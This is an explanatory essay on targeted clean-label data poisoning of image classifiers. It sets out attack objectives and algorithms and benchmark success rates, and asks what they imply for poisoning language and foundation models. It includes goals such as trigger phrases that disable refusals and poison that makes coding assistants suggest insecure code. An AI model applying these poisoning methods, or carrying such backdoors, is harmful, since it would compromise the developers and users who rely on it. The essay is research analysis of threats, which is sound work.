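# What fragile image-classifier poisoning implies for poisoning foundation models

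## What is targeted data poisoning, and what is different about a foundation model?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker need not break into anything to do this. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) points out that people who build datasets often collect material from anonymous sources on the web.

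Much of the early research on poisoning neural networks concerned image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups built poisoned pictures that looked normal and carried correct labels, yet made a classifier misread one chosen image. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested the best-known attacks on a common benchmark and concluded that their success depends heavily on the details of the test and may not carry over to realistic conditions. People now worry about foundation models, which are large models that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding agents are examples. It is not obvious whether the fragility of the old attacks means that foundation models are hard to poison too.

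### What an attacker can aim for

The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning and gives spam filtering as an early case. Researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to reject legitimate mail too. An owner who monitors the model's accuracy will usually notice the damage.

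Other attackers want the model to keep working well except on the inputs they care about. Suppose an airport trains a scanner to sort X-ray pictures of bags into "harmless" and "search", and a smuggler needs one particular bag to get through. Let x be the picture of that bag and f the scanner after training on clean and poisoned pictures together. The poisoning is *targeted* if it makes f(x) = "harmless" while f still agrees with an unpoisoned scanner on nearly all other bags. A routine accuracy test won't catch this, because the test is very unlikely to contain x.

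If the smuggler could also write the labels, they could simply submit a picture of the bag marked "harmless" for training. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) makes this point, then studies the harder case in which somebody competent checks the labels. Airport staff would label the smuggler's bag "search", so the smuggler instead submits a picture of a different, truly harmless bag, altered too faintly for staff to see. Staff correctly label it "harmless", which is why this is called a *clean-label* poison. The alteration is optimised so that the network represents the harmless bag much as it represents the smuggler's. To keep the alteration faint, researchers set a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. At ε = 8, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

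The smuggler's own bag goes through the scanner unaltered, which makes the attack *triggerless*. In a *backdoor* attack, the poisoned behaviour appears only when a *trigger* is present. For example, the scanner might learn to pass any bag with a certain sticker on it. A backdoor is reusable, but the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the later input. Shafahi and colleagues had in mind places where the attacker can't alter the later input, such as a staffed security desk. A backdoor can be clean-label too, because that term describes how the poison looks to whoever checks the training set, not what the model receives once it is in use.

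An attacker like the smuggler may know the victim's model (a white-box attack) or not (a black-box attack). In a black-box attack, the attacker typically designs the poison on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, hoping that it will work on the real one. In both cases, the success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's exact goal, which here is getting the scanner to pass the chosen bag.

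### Training a classifier

An image classifier is a stack of layers. All but the last turn the pixels into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weighs the features to pick a class. A developer can train the whole stack from scratch, starting from random values, but this takes a lot of images. To avoid this, developers commonly start with a network that someone else has trained on a large, general collection of images and fit it to the new task. Some freeze the pretrained layers and train only a new final layer. Others start from the pretrained values and update every layer, which is called end-to-end fine-tuning.

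A victim who reuses frozen layers presents a very different target from one who trains from scratch. With frozen layers, an attacker who downloads the same public network can work out exactly how the victim will represent any picture before the victim has trained anything. The part left to train can also be small. In one of their set-ups, Shafahi and colleagues fitted a final layer with 2,048 weights to 1,801 pictures of dogs and fish. With more weights than examples, such a layer can fit every picture it sees, including the poisoned one. When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to target, because they do not exist until training produces them. *MetaPoison* (2020), a later attack on image classifiers, treats from-scratch training as the harder case.

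### Training a language model

A language model goes through more steps, and the poison could enter at most of them.

Developers of foundation models gather web data by downloading public collections such as Common Crawl and running their own crawlers. They then filter the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists quality filtering, duplicate removal and safety filtering before training. A planted page can have an effect only if it is crawled and passes the filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier poisoning research for ignoring how the filters treat such pages.

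In pretraining, the developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjusts the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Formally, training lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus. Many developers finish with a shorter run on better data, known as midtraining. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) used 100 billion tokens for this stage, more than a quarter of them from web pages and about 1% from instruction data, so the boundaries between training stages are not sharp.

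The resulting model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training, meaning all the later stages, makes it a better one. Instruction tuning is supervised training on example requests and responses, which number from thousands to millions according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model has judged one response better than another. The developer can train a separate reward model on these comparisons or adjust the language model on them directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be the reward model or a program that checks whether the answer is correct. The OLMo 2 models, released with all their data in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*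 (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), went through the whole sequence of pretraining, midtraining, instruction tuning, direct preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

Multimodal models are trained in a similar way, with pictures, sound or video added. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that each addition brings its own weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra's training data included more than a billion images.

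### Where the two settings differ

In work on image classifiers, Shafahi and colleagues already imagined an outsider leaving images on the web for a scraper to find. Foundation models get data from many more kinds of supplier, at different stages of training. Besides web pages, OpenAI lists data from partners, conversations with users of its products (subject to their settings), text generated by its earlier models, and material from vendors and experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a similar list for Claude Opus 5 and adds preference data for reinforcement learning.

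An anonymous web author can reach only some of a foundation model's training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) says that outsiders can poison pretraining, but that poisoning a later stage requires access that ordinary web users lack. That division is probably a little too strict, since *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often get instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source communities, and struggle to vet it.

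The analogy with image classifiers is weakest when it comes to labels, because pretraining text has none. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so whoever writes a web page supplies both the inputs and the correct answers. Web authors therefore control by default what the model learns to answer, which Shafahi and colleagues did not allow their attacker to do. That attacker had to hide the poison inside a correctly labelled image, while someone who wants a language model to repeat a falsehood can just write it on a web page.

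Instruction tuning does have a kind of label, which is the response. A clean-label poison there would be a request paired with a response that a reviewer finds proper. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use the term in that sense in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, but they warn that vocabulary from image classification does not fully fit models that generate text. The evidence does not transfer directly either, because, according to NIST, researchers had tested the main clean-label targeted attacks almost entirely on images.

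OpenAI and Anthropic each report a training corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens of text. At that size, it matters whether the attacker's budget is measured by *poison count*, the number of poisoned examples, or by *poison rate*, their share of the training data. One setup that Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt put five poisons into a training set of 500 pictures, a rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker would have to supply 100 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, as much text as all of *Olmo 3*'s midtraining. Matching the count instead would take only five pages, which at a thousand tokens each would make up one part in two billion of the corpus.

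Research on classifiers mostly reported the amount of poison as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues objected that the same percentage can mean very different things in datasets of different sizes, which makes comparisons across papers unreliable. Studies of pretraining also assumed a percentage until *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) framed the question in terms of the number of poisoned documents.

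**More training follows the poison in a foundation model.** In the classifier experiments, the poison is usually in the last data the network trains on, and the researchers test the network straight afterwards. Poison in a web page is followed by midtraining, instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, mostly on clean data. *Persistence* is how much of the poisoned behaviour remains after further clean training, and it hardly came up for the airport scanner. The attacker faces a trade-off, because the data that strangers can most easily reach is also the data used earliest in training.

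**What behaviour an attacker would want.** The scanner has two possible outputs, and the smuggler wants one of them. A language model writes text, which can serve an attacker in many more ways. NIST adds misuse, a goal that classifiers never had. For example, a trigger phrase could switch off a model's refusals for anyone who knows it. Poison might also lead a coding assistant to suggest insecure code. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that target a concept instead of a fixed string, such as every input that discusses politics. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines whether poison can make an agent, a model that operates software by itself, carry out an action.

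The closest equivalent to the smuggler's bag would be a single question that the model answers wrongly. But people phrase a question in many ways, and an attacker who wants to mislead them has to cover most of the phrasings, which could make triggerless poisoning harder than it was for images. It could also be easier if the attacker only wants to shift a general opinion, because success then doesn't depend on the answer to any one question.

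### What "fragile" could be a fact about

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested image classifiers and made no claim about language models. Applying their finding to language models requires deciding what kind of fact it is, and there are at least three possibilities.

The fragility may be specific to the technique. A clean-label image poison depends on a calculation about how one network represents pictures, and the calculation fails if the victim's network differs enough from the attacker's surrogate. On this reading, the attack is fragile because of how it hides the poison. Poisoners who write their message in plain text don't need this calculation, so the old results should give little reassurance about foundation models. But attacks that try to hide an optimised pattern in text, or in a multimodal model's training images, should be similarly fragile.

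The fragility may instead come from the attacker's goal. The smuggler's bag resembles thousands of others that the clean data labels correctly, and training on those makes the scanner more likely to classify it correctly too. A rare sticker has no such clean examples to counteract the poison. If that is the real obstacle, backdoors should work well in foundation models, while attempts to change the answer to an ordinary question should mostly fail, however plainly the attacker writes. The benchmark counts somewhat against this as the full explanation, since it found that backdoor attacks were also sensitive to the set-up. But the backdoors it examined in detail were clean-label attacks that were also produced by optimisation. Without an undisguised attack for comparison, the benchmark cannot show whether the fragility comes from the goal or the technique.

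The broadest possibility is that *neural networks in general* resist small amounts of bad data. The idea predates the benchmark. In 2017 Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that neural networks are "more resilient" to poisoning than other learning algorithms. *MetaPoison* quotes this remark and disputes it, attributing the failure to a limitation of the attack method. If the networks themselves are resistant, foundation models should be safer than classifiers, because their training includes far more clean data and several further rounds after the poison. If dilution protects a model, an attacker has to poison a constant fraction of the corpus, so the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the corpus, whereas a larger corpus gives no protection if a fixed number is enough.

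These explanations can each be partly true, and we can rarely distinguish between them from a single attack's success or failure. Informative experiments change one thing at a time, comparing the same goal with and without a disguise, the same plain text with and without a trigger, or the same number of poisoned examples in corpora of different sizes.

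## How are clean-label image poisons made?

The smuggler can submit faintly altered pictures of harmless bags but cannot choose the labels, so the alterations have to do all the work. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, use a luggage scanner much like this one to state the problem formally. The training set holds N pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. The smuggler controls P of them, usually under 1%, and adds a small change Δᵢ to each. The scanner's owner then trains a network with weights θ on the whole set. Let t be the picture of the smuggler's own bag, and let ℓ(x, y; θ) be the loss, a number that is low when a network with weights θ confidently gives picture x the label y. The smuggler's problem is:

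choose Δ to minimise ℓ(t, "harmless"; θ(Δ)),

where θ(Δ) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, and Δᵢ is zero for every image they don't control. Choosing Δ is a *bilevel* problem, because one minimisation is nested inside another. The inner minimisation is the model owner's ordinary training. In the outer one, the attacker minimises an objective that depends on Δ only through the weights that training produces.

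### Why an exact solution is so expensive

Goldblum and colleagues recount that early attackers could solve the inner problem exactly for support vector machines, simple models that separate two classes with a straight boundary. Attackers can't do this for a deep network, whose owner reaches the final weights through many small steps, each of which moves θ slightly down the gradient of the training loss.

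To know which way to nudge a pixel, the smuggler needs the derivative of the final loss with respect to that pixel. The pixel affects training every time its picture comes up, and each of those effects passes through all the later steps. For a run of T steps, the chain rule gives

dℓ/dΔ = Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂θₖ) · (∂θₖ/∂Δ), summed over k = 1 to T.

∂ℓ/∂θₖ is the effect of the weights after step k on the final loss, and ∂θₖ/∂Δ is the direct effect of the altered pictures on step k alone. Computing ∂ℓ/∂θₖ means working backwards from the end of training, which requires the intermediate results of the entire run. Storing them all would take terabytes even for a toy classifier of handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). *MetaPoison* estimates that a full run in its setting takes about 100,000 steps, and the attacker would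 have to go back through all of them after every adjustment to the poison.

This has changed somewhat since 2020. Engstrom and colleagues save only a few intermediate states and rerun stretches of training to recover the others, which lets them compute exact derivatives through thousands of training steps for models with billions of weights. With ordinary training procedures, though, the derivatives were often infinite or useless because the final loss changed too erratically with the data, so they had to modify the network to make it respond more smoothly. They then used the method to reduce a classifier's overall accuracy, not to make it misclassify one chosen picture. The attack also wasn't clean-label, since the poison could take any valid pixel values and alter labels.

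An exact derivative also applies to only one training run, with one random starting point and one order of images, and the model owner's run will differ in both. *MetaPoison* reports that poison fitted to a single surrogate network overfits to it and fails to steer newly initialised networks. The attacker therefore needs poison that works reasonably well across many possible runs, even if it is optimal for none.

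Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several easier problems to solve in place of the original. Researchers still use the resulting methods. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three of them and found that success varied widely with the target picture.

### Feature collision

The problem becomes much simpler if the owner reuses frozen layers. The features φ(x) of a picture x then don't depend on the poison, and all that remains of the inner problem is to fit a final linear layer. Shafahi and colleagues start from a picture b of a harmless bag and look for a poison p that solves

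p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² measures how far the poison's features are from the target's, ‖x − b‖² measures how far its pixels are from b's, and β sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's with a step that pulls the pixels partway back towards b. Shafahi and colleagues also tested a variant that dropped the pixel-distance penalty and instead capped every pixel change at ε = 2, which worked just as well in their test with frozen layers.

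A small example shows why a collision matters. Suppose the frozen layers reduce each picture to two numbers. The training set has two bags labelled "search", at (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two labelled "harmless", at (4, 0) and (4, 4). The final layer separates the classes with the straight line that leaves the widest gap between them, which is the vertical line x = 2. The smuggler's bag is at (1, 2), so the scanner classifies it as "search".

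Now the smuggler adds one poisoned picture of a harmless bag whose features are also (1, 2). Staff correctly label it "harmless". The boundary now has to pass between this picture and the two "search" bags, and the position that leaves the widest gap is 0.5. This puts the smuggler's bag, which was never in the training set, on the "harmless" side. All four original bags are still on the correct side.

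In a real network with 2,048 features, Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. When they retrained every layer, the boundary hardly moved. Training instead corrected the flaw in the features that the poison exploited, by adjusting the early layers until the poison's features were back among those of its own class. The target's features stayed where they were.

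The remedy was to blend a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into about 50 different base pictures before optimising them. This made the poisons harder for the network to separate from the target, so when training moved the poisons back into their own class, the target often moved with them. The faint copy also makes the poisons easier to notice.

### Surrounding the target

A collision is also hard to arrange without the owner's exact network. In the example, if the owner's network differs a little from the smuggler's, the poison might land at (2.2, 2). The boundary then settles at 1.1, and the network again classifies the smuggler's bag, at 1, as "search". The attack fails even though the poison is still the closest training picture to the smuggler's bag, 1.2 units away compared with about 2.2 for either "search" bag.

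Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, recognized that poisons should surround the target rather than sit as close to it as possible. Two poisons at (1, 0) and (1, 4) are each 2 units from the target, farther than the poison that just failed, but they return the boundary to 0.5 and the target crosses it. The target lies on the segment between the two poisons, so any straight line that puts both of them on its "harmless" side puts the target there too.

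The same holds with more poisons and more features. A linear layer labels a picture "harmless" when a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant, is higher for that class than for any other. If this is true of every poison, it is true of any weighted average of them. All these averages together form the poisons' *convex polytope*. Zhu and colleagues also proved the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier will label all the poisons "harmless" and the target something else.

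The attacker, who doesn't have the owner's network, trains m surrogates and tries to enclose the target in all of them at once. With φᵢ for the features in surrogate i and pⱼ for the poisons, the convex polytope attack minimises

Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖², with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 for each surrogate.

The coefficients cᵢⱼ specify the target's position in the polytope and can differ between surrogates. Each round of the algorithm finds the best coefficients, takes one gradient step on the pictures and clips the changes to ε. Zhu and colleagues used up to 18 surrogates and switched off random units in each while optimizing the pictures, so that every surrogate represented many slightly different networks. To attack owners who retrain all the layers, Zhu and colleagues imposed the same condition at several depths of the network.

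Surrounding the target also constrains each picture less than a collision does. When Zhu and colleagues forced collisions in many surrogates at once, traces of the target became visible, such as a fish's tail in a picture of a hook. Their own attack, which surrounds the target, left hardly any such pattern, although it allowed pixel changes of up to 25.5, which can look noisy.

There is a weakness in the objective. It reaches zero as soon as the target is anywhere inside the polytope, so the optimisation tends to stop with the target near the edge, and a small difference in the owner's features can put it outside again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed this by setting every coefficient to 1/k, where k is the number of poisons:

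minimise Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

This holds the target at the poisons' average position. They tried nine sets of fixed but unequal coefficients to check that centring the target mattered, and not just fixing the coefficients. The more even sets generally did better, particularly against unfamiliar networks. They also replaced φᵢ(t) with its average over several photographs of the same object from different angles, which would help a smuggler who can't predict how the bag will lie on the belt.

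### Looking two steps ahead

All of these methods aim at fixed features, which an owner who trains from scratch doesn't have. *MetaPoison* returns to the bilevel problem and shortens the inner part. Starting from a partly trained surrogate with weights θ₀, it simulates two training steps on data that includes the poison, and then asks how the poison should have differed:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α · (gradient of the training loss at θ₀)

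θ₂ = θ₁ − α · (gradient of the training loss at θ₁)

Δ ← Δ − η · (gradient of ℓ(t, "harmless"; θ₂) with respect to Δ)

The constants α and η are step sizes. After each update, the attacker clips the changes to ε = 8 and separately allows a slight shift in colours.

Simulating just two steps out of 100,000 can be enough. *MetaPoison* cites a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, while numerical errors build up as the simulation gets longer. A short simulation is also less likely to fit the random details of one run.

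To cover the rest of training, the attacker uses 24 surrogate networks at staggered stages, from barely trained to well advanced, and averages each update to the poison over all of them. Every surrogate then trains for one more epoch (one pass through the clean data), restarting from random weights once it reaches the last stage. The poison therefore has to push the owner's network in the direction the attacker wants at every stage of training.

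In a test on a pretrained network, the features of the method's poisons did not overlap with the target's at all, but retraining on the poisons still moved the target across the decision boundary. The poisons therefore do not rely on feature collision, and there is no simple geometric account of how they work.

### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues started from the attack that the labelling rule forbids, which is to insert t itself with the label "harmless". The owner's training would then lower ℓ(t, "harmless"; θ) step by step. A training picture affects the weights only through the gradient it produces, so the smuggler might do nearly as well with correctly labelled pictures that produce a similar gradient.

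Let g_adv be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of ℓ(t, "harmless"; θ). Let g_poison be the sum of the gradients that the P poisoned pictures produce with their correct labels. The attack minimises

B(Δ, θ) = 1 − (g_adv · g_poison) / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of gradients changes dramatically in the course of training. The algorithm goes as follows:

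1. Take one network that has already been through clean training, and keep its weights θ fixed.
2. Pick P training pictures that are labelled "harmless" and give each a random change within ε.
3. Randomly shift, crop or flip the altered pictures, as the owner's training may do, and compute B.
4. Adjust the changes to reduce B, clip them to ε, and go back to step 3, for 250 rounds in all.
5. Repeat everything from step 2 with new random changes, eight times in total, and keep the set with the lowest B.

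Nothing here simulates training. Each round involves only the poisoned pictures, so the smuggler doesn't need the rest of the training set.

Geiping and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Let g_train be the gradient of the owner's whole training loss, γ the angle between it and g_adv, and L a bound on how fast g_adv can change as the weights move. One training step of size α then changes the smuggler's loss by at most

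−α ‖g_adv‖ ‖g_train‖ cos γ + α² L ‖g_train‖².

This is negative, and the smuggler gains, whenever αL < cos γ · ‖g_adv‖ / ‖g_train‖. (This ratio is upside down in the paper's proposition but correct in its proof.) According to the paper, g_adv shrinks to zero if the steps stay small enough and cos γ stays above some fixed positive number from some point in training onwards. The owner has then unwittingly trained the network until the smuggler's loss has levelled off, but the scanner may still not pass the bag, because a loss can level off while it is still high.

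The result requires the gradients to stay aligned, which the algorithm does not ensure. The algorithm aligns them at one set of weights, but the result requires alignment at nearly every step of a training run whose starting weights are unknown. The algorithm also aligns the poison's gradient, while the result concerns the gradient of the whole training set. Usually at least 99% of that set is clean, and it includes bags like the smuggler's that are labeled "search".

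The evidence that alignment persists comes from an experiment in which Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine between g_adv and the gradients of the owner's training batches in a ResNet-18, a common image network. Without poison, the average cosine became negative after the first phase of training, so ordinary training was working against the attacker, but with poison it stayed positive to the end. This result supports the assumption well in this set-up, but doesn't guarantee that it holds for a different network or training procedure.

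### What the methods cost

Most of these researchers worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Using this dataset, Aghakhani and colleagues needed about 17 hours on one graphics processor to make five convex polytope poisons for a single target. Finding the coefficients took about 15 of those hours. Bullseye Polytope, which skips that step, took 47 minutes. The ratio between the two methods' times grows with the number of poisons. For ten poisons and a shorter optimisation, convex polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took seven.

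*MetaPoison* made 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 in only about six GPU-hours. But its simulated steps run through the whole training set, including the clean pictures, so the computation grows with the size of the dataset. Geiping and colleagues put the total at the equivalent of nearly 9,000 epochs of ordinary training. For ImageNet, which has over a million larger pictures, they estimated more than 500 GPU-days. Gradient matching took under four GPU-hours, less than 1/3,000 of that estimate.

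The larger figure is an extrapolation, and Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that caching and parallel computing could reduce it. They had little reason to exaggerate it, since the five people who wrote *MetaPoison* also worked on *Witches' Brew*. The smaller figure leaves out training the surrogate, because the team downloaded one that was already public.

### What each method assumes about the victim

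| Method | What the attacker needs | What must hold in the victim's training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | The victim's pretrained network, with its weights | The features barely change after the poison goes in |
| Convex polytope | Surrogates trained on data similar to the victim's | The final layer fits every poison, and the target falls inside the polytope |
| Bullseye Polytope | The same kind of surrogates | The same, with more room for error |
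| MetaPoison | A training set, and surrogates trained roughly as the victim will train | Two simulated steps predict the poison's effect over a full run |
| Gradient matching | The victim's architecture, one trained network and the pictures to be altered | Gradients aligned at one set of weights stay aligned throughout |

Some of these assumptions are easier to meet than others. Shafahi and colleagues consider theirs reasonable because many victims reuse public networks. Aghakhani and colleagues mostly assume the attacker knows the data used to pretrain the victim's layers, which is a strong assumption. Their attack's advantage over the convex polytope attack nearly vanished when the surrogates had trained on entirely different pictures. Gradient matching assumes the least about the training run, since the attacker knows neither the starting weights nor the order of the pictures. But like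 the other attacks, it needs inputs that can be changed by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words.

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the experimental designs and found that neither the feature collision paper nor the convex polytope paper had tested its attack on a network trained from scratch, or on one trained with randomly cropped and flipped images, as is standard.

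## How well do these poisons hold up under realistic training?

Each of these attacks worked in the paper that introduced it, but each team had chosen its own network, dataset and training procedure. The feature collision experiments used 30 trials each and the convex polytope experiments 50, always against the same pretrained networks and mostly with a single pair of classes. In a 2021 benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the same tests on these attacks and several others, with 100 trials for nearly every test. For each trial, they randomly selected one of ten trained networks, a target picture, the wrong class the attacker wanted and the pictures to poison. A trial counted as a success only if the retrained network put the target in that class.

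In reconstructions of the original set-ups, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%, so the original results were real. The rates were a little lower with the original class pairs, at 80% and 83% respectively, so the first teams had not picked unusually easy classes.

The benchmark also covers two backdoors whose poisons look correctly labelled. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts pictures until they are hard for a network to classify, then adds a small patch, which makes the victim's network more likely to rely on the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker uses feature collision to make normal-looking pictures resemble patched ones in the network's features. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 86% of trials and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%.

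### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition of each set-up at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Condition changed | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original set-up) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard data augmentation and optimiser | 51 | 19 or 12 | 1 | 11 |
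| Victim uses ResNet-18 | 4 | 88 (as before) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes limited to ε = 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Victim's layers pretrained on different data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | 86 (as before) | 2 |
| Target picture mirrored | 7 | 40 | not tested | not tested |

The two figures for convex polytope under augmentation, 19% in the main text and 12% in the appendix, come from the same paper. Both show that augmentation removes most of the attack's success.

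Augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each picture. This disturbs the fine pattern in the poison and also produces a better classifier, which may matter just as much. Without augmentation, the small network in the feature collision test got 26% of ordinary test pictures wrong. With it, the network got 14% to 18% wrong, depending on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. For ResNet-18, the error fell from 13% to 5%. So part of the original success probably came from attacking networks that were not very accurate.

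Schwarzschild and colleagues also cite the optimiser as a reason these attacks weaken under realistic training. Earlier work had tested both triggerless attacks only on networks pretrained with the Adam optimiser, while most people train image networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The paper describes SGD-trained networks as much harder to poison. This was true for convex polytope, which with augmentation succeeded in 37% of trials using Adam but 12% using SGD. Feature collision's success rate instead rose from 42% with Adam to 51% with SGD.

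The attacks were sensitive to different changes in the training setup. Convex polytope's success rate barely fell under the tighter pixel limit and rose when the victim had pretrained on a different dataset, but the attack failed against an unfamiliar network. Feature collision's success rate fell to 4% just from replacing the small network with ResNet-18. Three of the four attacks stayed below 20% when the attacker didn't know the victim's network. The clean-label backdoor was the exception because its original test already used different networks to design the poison and to train on it.

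### What a fixed poison rate hides

To test their objection to measuring poison as a percentage, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poison rate at 1% and enlarged the dataset from 500 images (5 poisons) to 50,000 (500 poisons). Convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%. The clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%, with nearly all of the rise coming after 200 poisons, and feature collision's rose unevenly from 46% to 78%. Whether convex polytope or the clean-label backdoor appears stronger therefore depends on the dataset size the evaluator chooses.

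These tests still used each attack's own set-up, so the team repeated them under identical conditions. Convex polytope's success rate rose from 19% to 33% and then fell to 4%, while feature collision's varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. Neither backdoor attack exceeded 10%. On these classifiers, then, neither a 1% poisoning rate nor the number of poisons alone predicts success, although a near-constant number was enough for some attacks on language models.

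Increasing the number of poisons in a training set of fixed size has a more predictable effect. In a set of 2,500 pictures, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time with 25 poisons and 93% with 250, as long as the attacker knew the network. But the poisons all come from one class, and each class had only 250 pictures, so using 250 poisons meant altering every picture in the class. To see how much of a class one outsider might supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names. Depending on the class, the most common source provided between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results.

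### Results on the common benchmark

The benchmark limits pixel changes to ε = 8 and has two kinds of task. In the transfer task, the victim reuses frozen layers trained on other pictures and fits a final layer to 2,500 pictures from CIFAR-10, of which 25 are poisoned. In the from-scratch task, the victim trains a new network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, including 500 poisons. Both tasks also have a version with 250 poisons on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. Success rates are again in percent.

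| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known network | CIFAR-10 transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, known network | TinyImageNet transfer, unknown network | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
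| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Some of these numbers are inexact. The paper's appendix gives lower transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for several attacks, including 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope against a known network. The hidden-trigger backdoor's figure for training from scratch should probably be 1.67%, the average of its results on three networks.

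The from-scratch rates on CIFAR-10 are averages over 100 trials on each of those three networks, so convex polytope's 0.67% is two successes in 300. Two of the three networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, misclassify roughly 5% and 7% of test pictures even without poison. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random picture would land in the attacker's class between 0.5% and 0.8% of the time. By this rough estimate, convex polytope did no better than no attack.

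Bullseye Polytope's success rate dropped the most. In CIFAR-10 transfer trials where the attacker designed the poison on a single surrogate network, it succeeded 85% of the time when the victim used that same network and 8.5% when the victim used another. In a separate test, feature collision's success against unknown networks rose from 17% to 69% when the attacker designed the poison on several architectures at once. This suggests that some of the black-box failure comes from using too few surrogates, although the test used 250 poisons, a whole class, which is the same extreme budget as before.

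Bullseye Polytope's 44% success rate on TinyImageNet shows that attacks on features can work even when the victim trains from scratch. The attacker in that test knew that the victim would use VGG16, a plain stack of layers without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, Geiping and colleagues used the Bullseye objective inside their own procedure and succeeded 79% of the time against a simple six-layer network, but 4% of the time against ResNet-18. Perhaps simpler networks learn more similar features from one training run to the next, so that the surrogate's features remain a useful guide to the victim's, but neither experiment tests this.

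### The reply from gradient matching

Gradient matching did much better than the other attacks when the victim model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and Geiping and colleagues concluded that poisoning is a credible threat even to large systems. They disagree with the benchmark paper less than it may seem. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both papers, and the benchmark paper also warns that some recent attacks are cause for concern.

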